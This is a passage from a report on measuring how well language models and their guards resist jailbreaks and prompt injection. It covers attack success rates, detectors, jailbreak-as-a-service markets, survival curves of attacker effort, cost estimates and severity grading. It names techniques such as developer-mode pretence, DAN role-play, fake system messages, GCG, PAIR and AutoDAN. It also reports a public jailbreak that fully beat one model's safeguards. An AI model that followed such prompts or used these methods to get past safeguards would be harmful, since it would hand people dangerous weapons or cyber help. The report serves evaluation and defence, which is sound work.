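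A detector can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), an automated attack jailbroke Llama 3 8B on 49 of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers' detector flagged none of these. The attack adjusted its prompts only to stop the model from refusing. The researchers therefore claim only that their detector can find new unsafe inputs that aren't adaptive.

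### Defences that leave less room to adapt

A developer can sometimes remove an attacker's options altogether. Suppose the restaurant chain's email assistant has no way to send anything outside the company. An attacker can rewrite a malicious email a thousand times and may well get the assistant to try to forward the price list, but the attempt will fail.

Some defences plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left out several of these because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They point out that this approach suits only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can plan its actions.

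In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, a less restrictive defence that checks each action against a set of rules. Progent reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handwritten attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. This test was small, with one attack template and a weak model, and the researchers say that a stronger, optimised attack might do better.

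Such rules help less with ordinary jailbreaks. When someone asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions, the harm is in the text itself, so there is no separate action to block.

### Most people copy

So far we have assumed that attackers respond to a patch, but most people who use jailbreaks may simply copy them. In the user study *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 41 of the 43 participants in the "Expert" groups imitated existing jailbreak prompts to some degree, often reusing names such as DAN. If most attackers are like them, tests with known prompts may represent the attack population better than an 800-query search.

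This objection is reasonable for the first few days or weeks after a patch. In the example, people who copy role-play prompts will keep failing 99% of the time until they find something else to copy, so the overall success rate will stay near 1.3%. But if just one person finds a better prompt and shares it, the rate can jump to 4% even though nearly everyone is still copying.

A small group can supply jailbreaks to many other people. The 28 long-term posters that Shen and colleagues identified shared an average of nine jailbreaks each, across several sites. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a more organised network, Storm-2139. Its "creators" built tools to get around the safeguards on AI services, and its "providers" adapted the tools and sold access at different prices. Users could then make illicit images without understanding how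 the tools worked. According to an email sent to Microsoft's lawyers, one service had over 3,500 users, but the company doesn't say whether it confirmed the number.

Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the criminal market had consolidated around lasting "jailbreak-as-a-service" providers. Trend Micro sells security products, so it has an interest in describing the threat as professional, but its finding agrees with Microsoft's. A provider with paying customers has a strong reason to replace a jailbreak as soon as it stops working.

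Novices may also be able to get new prompts without a skilled person. Some participants in *Don't Listen To Me* asked an AI model for ideas or for a whole jailbreak, and the attempts based on its ideas worked about as well as other prompts of the same type. Novices' reliance on copying therefore delays their response to a patch but probably doesn't prevent it. The delay helps least against skilled attackers who keep their methods private, since they don't have to wait for someone else to write a new prompt.

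### A jailbreak that nobody patched

Attackers have little reason to change a method that still works. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every undisguised request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. A jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then succeeded on 100% of the requests without modification.

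Using the public jailbreak took about 15 minutes. FAR.AI also developed two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time, so an attacker gained nothing by being more inventive. The public jailbreak uses the pretence that the model is in a developer test mode, much like the "Dev Mode v2" template popular with ChatGPT users in 2023. The general method has lasted for about three years, although this doesn't show how many people still use it.

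In this case, a test with old attacks would have given the right answer. More generally, if attackers switch only to methods that work better, then

$$R(\text{new},\text{new})\ \geq\ R(\text{old},\text{new})$$

A high success rate for old attacks is good evidence that a new model is weak, but a low rate is much poorer evidence that it is strong.

DeepSeek released the model's weights, so people can run their own copies, which the company can't patch. Struppek and colleagues say a working jailbreak can therefore stay in use indefinitely. So an attack population may be unusually stable when the defence is poor and never changes. This doesn't apply to every model, and according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up against FAR.AI's attacks.

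### Could the process of adaptation be stable?

Even if attacks keep changing, the way they respond to defences might not. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it has itself brought about would leave it unchanged. In terms of attack success, a stable defence $d^*$ satisfies

$$d^*\in\arg\min_{d}\,R(d^*,d)$$

so the developer can collect the attacks that people make against it and find no other defence that would do better on them.

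*Performative Prediction* proves that repeated retraining converges to a point where further retraining no longer changes the model, if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest shift in the data for each unit of change in the model, and let $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe how smooth and how strongly curved the loss function is. Each round of retraining then leaves at most a fraction $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ of the remaining distance to that point. If this ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves every round. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

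Jailbreaks can easily fail this condition. If attackers always use the method with the highest success rate, they will all switch from role-play to forged authorisations when a tiny patch cuts role-play's rate from 4.1% to 3.9%, just below the rate for forged authorisations. People who copy old prompts make the response more gradual, so they may help the process settle.

Perdomo and colleagues also give a simple example in which retraining alternates forever between two models. Something similar could happen to the restaurant chain. Suppose its guard can block plays or forged notes but not both, because blocking both would annoy too many customers, and either trick always works when it isn't blocked. In January everyone uses plays, so the chain trains the guard to block them. In February everyone uses notes, so the chain retrains the guard to block those, and plays work again. Each new guard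 would have stopped all of last month's attacks but stops none of this month's. Developers can avoid this by continuing to defend against old attacks, if they can tolerate the extra false alarms.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, more generally, that continual updating converges to performative stability if, on average, it eventually does about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. But a stable process can still perform badly. If the restaurant chain chose at random each day which trick to block, attackers would gain nothing by switching, and half of their attempts would succeed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable point end up where the performative risk is highest.

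A bigger obstacle is that the original theory assumes a fixed response, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. Attackers learn and share what they find, so the same defence will probably face better attacks next year than it does today, which would change $Q(d)$ even though $d$ stayed the same.

Still, the broad strategies may change slowly. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search produced. The search beat most of the defences by recombining familiar disguises, such as fake system messages. A fixed procedure for finding attacks could therefore remain useful after individual attacks go out of date, because it writes new ones for each defence. The procedure would still need updating as attackers improve. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, to write its attacks, and it failed in nearly a third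 of the scenarios that people broke.

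## What can be measured when attacks keep changing?

Testers can keep updating the measurement as new attacks appear. They can also measure the effort needed to break a model instead of how often attackers succeed. Some recent proposals grade each known jailbreak by how serious it is, which doesn't require a success rate.

### A detector that labels its own training data

The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues trained once and never updated slowly went out of date. They also tried retraining it every week. In one version they supplied correct labels, which in practice would mean paying people to read every prompt. In the other, called self-training, the current detector labelled the week's new prompts, and its successor learned from those labels as if they were correct. With each threshold set so that 0.1% of harmless prompts caused a false alarm, the results were:

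| Detector | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| Never retrained | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.7% |

Retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on correct ones because the jailbreaks changed slowly. If someone gives an old role-play character a new name, the detector may still label the prompt a jailbreak, with slightly less confidence. The next version learns the new name from that prompt and can then recognise later prompts that share only the name with it.

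Self-training needs enough correctly labelled data at the start and frequent retraining. With one week of correctly labelled data instead of a month, self-training caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for retraining on correct labels. When retraining was also cut to once a month, self-training caught 95.6%, practically the same as a detector that was never retrained.

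The self-trained detector also fails on attacks that are too unfamiliar. It caught only 10% of successful prompts from AutoDAN, an automated attack method missing from its training data, compared with 14% for GCG. In use, the detector would label most such prompts harmless, and its successor would be trained on those wrong labels. More weeks of self-training could plausibly make the problem worse, though Piet and colleagues didn't test this.

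The share of prompts that are jailbreaks may matter too. In the dataset it was about 17%, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produced roughly 20 wrongly labelled prompts alongside 3,900 real jailbreaks. If only 0.3% of real traffic consists of jailbreaks, as the team's partial check of WildChat suggested, a million prompts would contain 3,000 jailbreaks and cause about 1,000 false alarms. A quarter of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the new training data would then be harmless.

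A detector's own labels can't be used to measure its accuracy, because it always agrees with them. The researchers could calculate that it caught 99.7% only because they had the correct labels.

A second system, Active Monitoring, handles unfamiliar attacks by checking what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. If a prompt gets a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request with ten others, each for a different type of harm. If the answers then cover at least five types of harm, the prompt is probably a universal jailbreak. Active Monitoring caught 51% of successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of successful GCG prompts. On the main dataset, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks, fewer than the self-trained detector.

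That rate is too high for the system to supply training labels without human checks. In the million prompts above, the system would raise about 10,000 false alarms, more than three times the number of jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for analysts.

### Testing on an unfamiliar dataset

A tester can check how well a detector works on prompts from a source not used in its training, without waiting for new attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* did this with 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks and other attacks, using leave-one-dataset-out testing. This method trains a detector on 17 datasets and tests it on the remaining one, then repeats the process until each dataset has been used once as the test set.

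The detectors in the study were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The usual practice of training and testing on the same datasets overstated their AUC by 8.4 percentage points compared with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which tests a detector on a dataset excluded from its training. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. The usual practice also overstated accuracy on individual datasets by 1 to 25 points.

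One cause was that the detectors had partly learned to recognise datasets. Of the features that influenced them most, 28% were shortcuts that depended on which datasets were included. For example, if one dataset contains only jailbreaks from a forum and another contains only harmless questions from students, a detector can separate them by forum slang. It will then do badly on a jailbreak without slang.

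The range from 1 to 25 points is more useful for a forecast than the average, because nobody knows which dataset next year's attacks will resemble. If next year's attacks were exchangeable with the 18 datasets, the detector would have a 1 in 19 chance, or about 5%, of doing worse on them than on any of the 18. The relevant sample size is therefore the 18 datasets rather than the thousands of prompts in them.

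But there is little reason to think that next year's attacks are exchangeable with published datasets. Researchers often build datasets from the same sources, so the one left out may resemble the rest. For example, JailbreakHub, the collection that Shen's team released, included 50 prompts from JailbreakChat. Attackers may also invent methods unlike any in the 18 datasets. However, datasets also differ in formatting and topic, so the test could make new attacks look harder to detect than they are.

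Testers can also keep adding new attacks. Gray Swan draws its test attacks from its public contests and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026, it reported that an attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Whenever testers replace the attacks, they also have to run the new test on older models, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score means a safer model or an easier test.

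### Adjusting the threshold after every attack

A developer can also keep the same detector and adjust only its threshold. The original conformal method sets the threshold once, and its guarantee assumes that past and future attacks are exchangeable. An online rule that adjusts the threshold after every attack doesn't need this assumption.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the guard halts any conversation that scores at or below $\lambda_t$, the threshold when attack $t$ arrives. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the guard misses the attack and 0 if it stops it, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of attacks the developer is willing to miss. After each attack, the rule sets

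$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(m_t-\varepsilon)$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the steps. With $\eta=0.05$ and a target of 5%, each miss raises the threshold by 0.0475, and each stopped attack lowers it by 0.0025. The two balance when the guard misses one attack in 20. Adding up the steps over $T$ attacks gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t-\varepsilon=\frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta\,T}$$

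The threshold can't go far above 1, because the guard then stops everything and the threshold starts to fall. It can't go far below 0 for the opposite reason. The right-hand side is therefore at most 21/$T$ in absolute value, so after 1,000 attacks the share missed is within 2.1 percentage points of the target. Attackers can't prevent this, even if they know the rule and adapt to it.

But the result holds only for the average over time. The guard might stop every attack for 19 days and miss every attack on the twentieth. If attackers find prompts that the detector scores as harmless, the threshold will rise until the guard also halts many harmless conversations.

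A more serious problem is that the rule needs to know about every miss. A company learns at once that its guard has stopped a conversation, but a missed attack looks like ordinary use until someone recognises it. Suppose the company recognises all the attacks it stops but only a share $r$ of those it misses. The rule then keeps the recognised misses at 5% of recognised attacks, and the true share of missed attacks settles at

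$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+r\,(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The company's records show that the guard misses 5% of attacks. If the company recognises half of the guard's misses, the true rate is 9.5%. If it recognises a tenth, the true rate is 34%.

Late labels are also a problem. If a new jailbreak is used 1,000 times a day and reviewers take two weeks to label the attempts, as many as 14,000 may succeed before the threshold starts to adjust. By then, some attackers may have switched methods, and the developer will be adjusting the guard to a jailbreak that fewer people use. More frequent updates don't help if the labels are still two weeks old.

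### How long a model holds out

Success rates depend on how popular each attack is, but attacker effort (the time, money, computation or number of attempts an attack needs to succeed) depends less on this. For example, if a skilled person needs a week to break a model, that doesn't change with the number of people trying.

Some attackers will give up or run out of time before they succeed, and a fair measure has to include them. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They call these cases censored and use survival curves to include them.

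Suppose ten testers attack a chatbot. Three succeed, after two, five and eight hours. One gives up after three hours, and two after six. The other four are still unsuccessful at ten hours, when the test ends. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, looks at each moment when someone succeeds and asks what share of the people still trying failed to succeed at that moment. It then multiplies these shares:

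$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\leq t}\Big(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\Big)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of testers still trying at time $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number who succeed then.

| Hours | Testers still trying | Successes | Estimated chance that the chatbot holds out longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 90% × 7/8 = 79% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 79% × 4/5 = 63% |

The estimated chance that a tester breaks the chatbot within ten hours is therefore 37%. Dividing three successes by ten testers gives 30%, but that assumes the three who left early would have failed for the full ten hours. Averaging the three successful times gives five hours, which is misleading because it leaves out the seven testers who never succeeded. The curve never falls to 50%, so the median time is longer than ten hours, but we can't tell from the data how much longer.

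The method assumes that testers who stop early would have done about as well as those who keep going, but they may well quit because they are not making progress. The right figure is 30% if none of the three who quit would have succeeded, and 60% if all of them would have.

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, applied survival curves to three small models. He sent each of 60 harmful requests up to ten times with the same wording, stopping early if a judge marked an answer as a jailbreak. On Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, 48% of the requests failed all ten times, compared with 90% on Llama 3.2 3B and 93% on Qwen3 4B. These survival figures are simple proportions because every unsuccessful request got the same ten attempts.

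The study also shows how easily a summary can omit censored cases, here the requests that had not succeeded after ten attempts. It reports a median of two attempts to jailbreak Llama, which can't be right if 90% of requests failed all ten times. Two is apparently the median among the six requests that succeeded. The study also reports a median of two for Phi-3 Mini, but that model's survival curve was still at 57% after five attempts and fell below 50% only later.

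Topol also calculates the hazard, the chance that a request succeeds on the next attempt if it hasn't succeeded yet. Phi-3 Mini's hazard was highest in the first few attempts. Topol suggests that the model's safeguards weaken during this period, but a simpler explanation is that the easy requests succeed early, so the ones that remain are harder. This would lower the hazard even if the model didn't change. Suppose half of the requests have a 50% chance of success on every attempt and the other half have none. The hazard is then 25% on the first attempt, 17% on the second and 10% on the third.

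These attackers were about as simple as possible, since they repeated one sentence and did not adapt to the answers. The judge disagreed with human labels in 17% of cases when Topol checked it on another dataset, so some of the recorded jailbreaks may be false positives.

### Computation needed to reach 50% risk

To measure how much computation an attack uses, *Risk Under Pressure* counts floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. For a language model, this is roughly

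$$\text{operations}\approx 2\times\text{parameters}\times\text{tokens}$$

so an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 250 tokens uses about 4 trillion operations. The researchers added up the cost of running the target, the judge and any model that writes the attacks. They then plotted the share of harmful requests that had succeeded against the average computation spent per request. The main summary of each curve is the computation at which half of the requests have succeeded.

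The team tested ten models with downloadable weights and up to ten attack steps per request. These are some of the results on HarmBench requests, in trillions of operations:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model with GCG takes 20 times as much computation as breaking the smaller one, but with simple templates it takes only about three times as much. The true increase for templates may be greater, because the total includes running an 8-billion-parameter judge, which is much bigger than the smallest target. An attacker who reads the answers doesn't need this judge.

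Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B harder to break with PAIR and slightly harder with templates, but easier with GCG, so no single figure can describe how much effort it takes to break the model. An attacker who can use any of these methods would probably choose the one that takes the least effort, which here is always the templates.

The effort an attack takes also depends on what the attacker requests. On the model with extra safety training, the computation templates needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold between types of harm. Harassment was among the types that needed the most computation, and cybercrime among those that needed the least. If attackers switched from harassment to cybercrime, the average effort per success would fall even if the model and the attack method stayed the same.

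When attacks never reach 50% success, the study records the computation needed as infinite, but the result is censored. PAIR, for example, had succeeded on 42% of requests after ten steps against one version of Tulu 3, another open model, and a few more steps might have taken it past 50%.

Computation may also be the wrong measure of how hard an attack is to carry out. The GCG runs took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request, which won't stop anyone who has the hardware. GCG also needs access to the model's weights, which is probably a bigger obstacle, and a count of operations doesn't include it.

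### Expert hours

Human time is a better measure when an attack requires ideas. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert at the institute needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and over seven hours on the second. The jailbreaks worked about equally well, but the second took roughly 40 times as long to find.

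The increase is good evidence that the second model had better safeguards, but the factor of 40 is very uncertain because the institute describes only one expert's time for each model. If success were equally likely in every minute of work, a 95% interval for the factor would run from about 1 to about 1,600.

The two times also measure different kinds of work. The expert used a publicly known vulnerability on the first model but had to develop a new attack for the second. If someone had published that attack a day earlier, the second test might also have taken minutes.

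*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute says that progress on safeguards can seem rapid or very slow depending on which models and types of misuse one measures. It reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

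The institute found little sign that more capable models take longer to break. Using results from a public contest, it compared models' resistance to attacks with their scores on a science test, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concludes that strong safeguards come mainly from work on the safeguards themselves. Past improvements in capability are therefore a poor basis for forecasting how much effort the next model will take to break.

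### A price in dollars

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) estimated what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online communities. These include personas, encodings, follow-up messages, and documents with gaps for the model to fill. The blocks can be combined in over 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over 23 main strategies, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

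They tried these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one area. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per area, then tried the more successful ones on another 24. They used all 72 only for combinations that passed both rounds.

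| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks in the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |

Unlike most jailbreak tests, the random search lets the tester draw a sample from a population. That population is stable because it consists of every valid combination of a fixed list of parts. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the $3/n$ rule puts the share that work below about 0.3%, so finding one would take more than 330 tries on average. Multiplying that number by the price of each try gives a lower bound on the cost.

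But attackers don't have to use FAR.AI's population of attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search for a prompt by watching how the target responds, because these cost too much to run at this scale. They note that these methods can work particularly well against the most robust models. The $14,000 figure is therefore least informative for the models that did best, since the attackers most likely to break them would use methods that weren't tested.

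Skill greatly increased the success rate. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and about 2%. Random search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks on Grok as on Gemini, but the expert found only 1.7 times as many. A skilled attacker would therefore notice less difference between the two models than their prices suggest.

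The expert mostly did better against the same weak points. Across the ten combinations of these two models and the five areas, the random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. *Risk Under Pressure* found similar agreement of at least 0.91 between its results on two sets of harmful requests. Rankings by effort may therefore be more stable than the amounts of effort, at least while the methods stay similar. The Qwen3 results show that a different method can change the ranking.

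The judge probably made the models look somewhat harder to break than they are. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If those rates applied throughout, the judge would be expected to record a 75% success rate for a combination that actually worked on about 98% of requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but they don't expect this to change the ranking.

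The price assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so it leaves out the work of building them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's shorter account, says the figure measures how hard a jailbreak is to find and is not a market price. It also says that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every area. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because a jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one area, and even the expert found none for biology on Grok 4.5.

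### What happens when someone publishes the method

Effort can change as suddenly as a success rate. Suppose it takes an expert seven hours to develop a jailbreak, and the expert then posts it online. A thousand other people each spend 10 minutes finding and using it. The average effort is

$$\frac{420+1{,}000\times 10}{1{,}001}\approx 10.4\ \text{minutes}$$

The seven hours still accurately measure how hard the jailbreak was to invent, but they no longer reflect the work most attackers face. This happened in FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where a public jailbreak for an older model worked in about 15 minutes.

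Publishing an attack can also make it harder to use later, if the company responds. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques they collected because they expected that companies had blocked the exact prompts but that the underlying ideas would still work in a new form. The effort needed to use a method may therefore fall to almost nothing when someone posts it, rise when the company blocks that wording, and fall again when someone finds a new version.

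Even without publication, the time until the first success depends on how many people are trying. If an expert needs seven hours on average and success is equally likely at any moment, 100 experts working separately will produce the first jailbreak after about four minutes on average. Each expert would still need seven hours on average, so a developer who wants to know how long the safeguards will hold also needs to know how many experts are trying.

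Effort therefore depends less than a success rate does on how often each attack method is used, but it still depends on the attackers' skills, tools, requests and numbers. Some of these can change quickly. If FAR.AI or anyone else released a toolkit that combined jailbreaks automatically, a novice could run the same random search without knowing how any of the attacks worked.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

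Once someone finds a jailbreak, evaluators can assess it without knowing how often attacks succeed. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. It resembles CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws. The criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, how broad its scope is and how easy it is to deploy.

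The draft scale from Anthropic mentioned earlier, which covers cyber jailbreaks, shows how such a system can work. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain it?

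The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the company had no quick way to fix the problem.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do scores zero. Suppose the restaurant chain prints the recipe for its sauce on every bottle. A jailbreak that gets the recipe from the chatbot would score zero even if it worked every time. One that revealed the code to the safe might be serious even if it worked only once in a hundred attempts. Unlike a success rate, which counts both jailbreaks the same way, the grade measures how much a success is worth.

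The system separates two kinds of expertise. One jailbreak might produce malware good enough to help a professional hacker, but only after days of careful prompting by someone who understands language models. Another might be a single sentence that anyone can paste, but its results would help only beginners. Both could have the same success rate in a test.

Grading a jailbreak doesn't require a population of attacks, but the grade can rise when the jailbreak becomes public and fall when other tools catch up, as with Log4Shell. Each grade therefore needs a date, and someone has to check it again when circumstances change.

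People can also disagree about the scores. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes the experience of FAR.AI, the organization he leads, which tests models for several developers before release. He says the developers listen to jailbreak reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are and decide on their own when to update their safeguards. A shared scale would at least show which score they disagree about, but a company grading a jailbreak of its own model would still have a conflict of interest.

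Grades also can't show how many serious jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Ten reports at the highest level might mean that a model is weak or many people have searched it thoroughly. Researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through an Anthropic programme, so Anthropic may well receive more reports than a company with a weaker model and no such programme.

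## How should a robustness claim be worded?

Most people never see a developer's test data, only a sentence or two about the results. Whether the tests support that sentence depends on what kind of claim it makes. The restaurant chain, for example, could publish any of these about its chatbot:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Result of one test | "None of the 300 attempts in our March test obtained a secret." | A record of the attempts and of how someone judged them |
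| Estimate for a named population | "Fewer than 1% of the attempts that customers made in March succeeded." | A random sample of those attempts, and a judge with known error rates |
| Guarantee under stated assumptions | "If the next attack is exchangeable with last month's, our guard has at least a 95% chance of stopping it." | A proof, and separate evidence for the "if" |
| Statement of effort | "Half of our testers needed more than 20 hours to get the recipe." | Times for people of known skill and access, including those who gave up |
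| No universal jailbreak found | "Twelve testers spent 480 hours and found no universal jailbreak." | A definition of "universal", and a record of how the testers searched |

A claim that only reports what happened in a test is the easiest to support, and it stays true whatever attackers do later. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a descriptive claim. They call an estimate for a population an inferential claim, because it goes beyond the cases tested. A claim that a system is safe, or safer than another, is what they call evaluative, and it needs an argument as well as numbers. If one chatbot leaks a recipe in 5% of attempts and another leaks the code to a safe in 1%, the success rates alone can't show which is safer, because the leaks may not be equally harmful.

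Anyone with the right training can check the proof behind a robustness guarantee, but the guarantee's assumption about attackers is an empirical claim. A developer with no evidence for that assumption should at least word the guarantee as conditional on it.

A finding that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends heavily on how "universal" is defined. FAR.AI required a jailbreak to work on at least 75% of the requests in one area, so a method that worked on 70% wouldn't count. The chain should therefore include the best result its testers achieved. It can also turn the 480 hours into a rough statement of effort. If testers like these find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/480, or one per 160 hours. At that rate, a thousand equally skilled people who spent an hour each would find about six. The constant rate is doubtful because people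 learn as they go, but readers can see the assumption and disagree with it.

### Nine things to state

To know what a success rate covers, a reader needs:

- the harmful requests, and where they came from
- the attackers' skills and access, including whether they could read refusals or knew how the defence worked
- the number of attempts, or the time or money, that each attacker could use
- the judge, with its rates of missed successes and false alarms
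- the rule for combining several attempts into one result
- the dates of the attacks, not just of the publication
- the exact system, including its version, its instructions and the filters that were on
- the uncertainty, allowing for the fact that attempts by one person or with one method are related
- the events that would make the claim lapse

The restaurant chain could fit all of this in one paragraph: "From 2 to 6 March 2026, 40 paid testers with ordinary customer accounts tried to get four secrets from version 2.1 of our chatbot, with its usual filter on. Each tester had up to ten attempts per secret. At least one attempt worked in 12 of the 160 pairings of tester and secret, or 7.5%. Allowing for differences between testers, the 95% interval is 4% to 14% for testers recruited in the same way. Two employees read every response and disagreed on 1% of them. This result no longer applies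 if we change the model, its instructions or the filter, or if someone publishes a better attack."

Nobody who reads this will think that it covers professional criminals, although "7.5% of attacks succeed" could easily give that impression.

Even an undramatic change to a product can make a robustness claim outdated. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85%. The aim was to stop blocking harmless questions, and the model still refused work such as virology and toxicology. But any success rate measured against the old biology safeguards no longer described the product, although it was still called Fable 5. A claim about its cyber safeguards could have remained valid, provided the wording separated them from the biology safeguards.

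Developers should also decide in advance which results would change their minds, because otherwise they can explain away almost any result afterwards. Anthropic judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but asked what kind of higher number would have crossed it.

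### Comparing two systems

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for anyone who wants to compare success rates:

1. Define what the test is meant to measure, for example with a probabilistic threat model.
2. Choose target quantities that are comparable and that would support the intended conclusion.
3. Check that answering each harmful request really would meet the stated definition of a success.
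4. Report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, and correct for any large differences.

The fourth is probably the easiest to neglect, because testers often assume that using the same judge for every model makes a comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models.

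For single attempts, the correction only requires rearranging the formula for judge errors from the beginning of this report:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose two chatbots both have a measured success rate of 4%, and the judge catches 90% of real successes on each. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the first chatbot's harmless responses and 3% of the second's, correcting for these errors gives success rates of 3.4% and 1.1%. The first chatbot is about three times as vulnerable, though the measured rates are the same. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If the judge actually flags 4% of the second chatbot's harmless responses, that chatbot's corrected success rate is zero.

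Testers have to plan for this before they start. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of success rates are often ambiguous and the code released with a paper often omits the calculation. They say a bad comparison usually can't be repaired afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs weren't enough.

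The recommendations don't apply to testers who only want to find failures, since one real failure is useful however often it occurs. They also cover comparisons rather than forecasts, so a developer who follows all four still has to add an expiry condition.

### What companies write

Anthropic's launch announcement of June 9, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, introduced Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use". This judgment sets no limits on who is attacking or what they want. The announcement also reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is useful to customers who worry about interruptions, but it covers all sessions, so it doesn't measure how many attacks get through.

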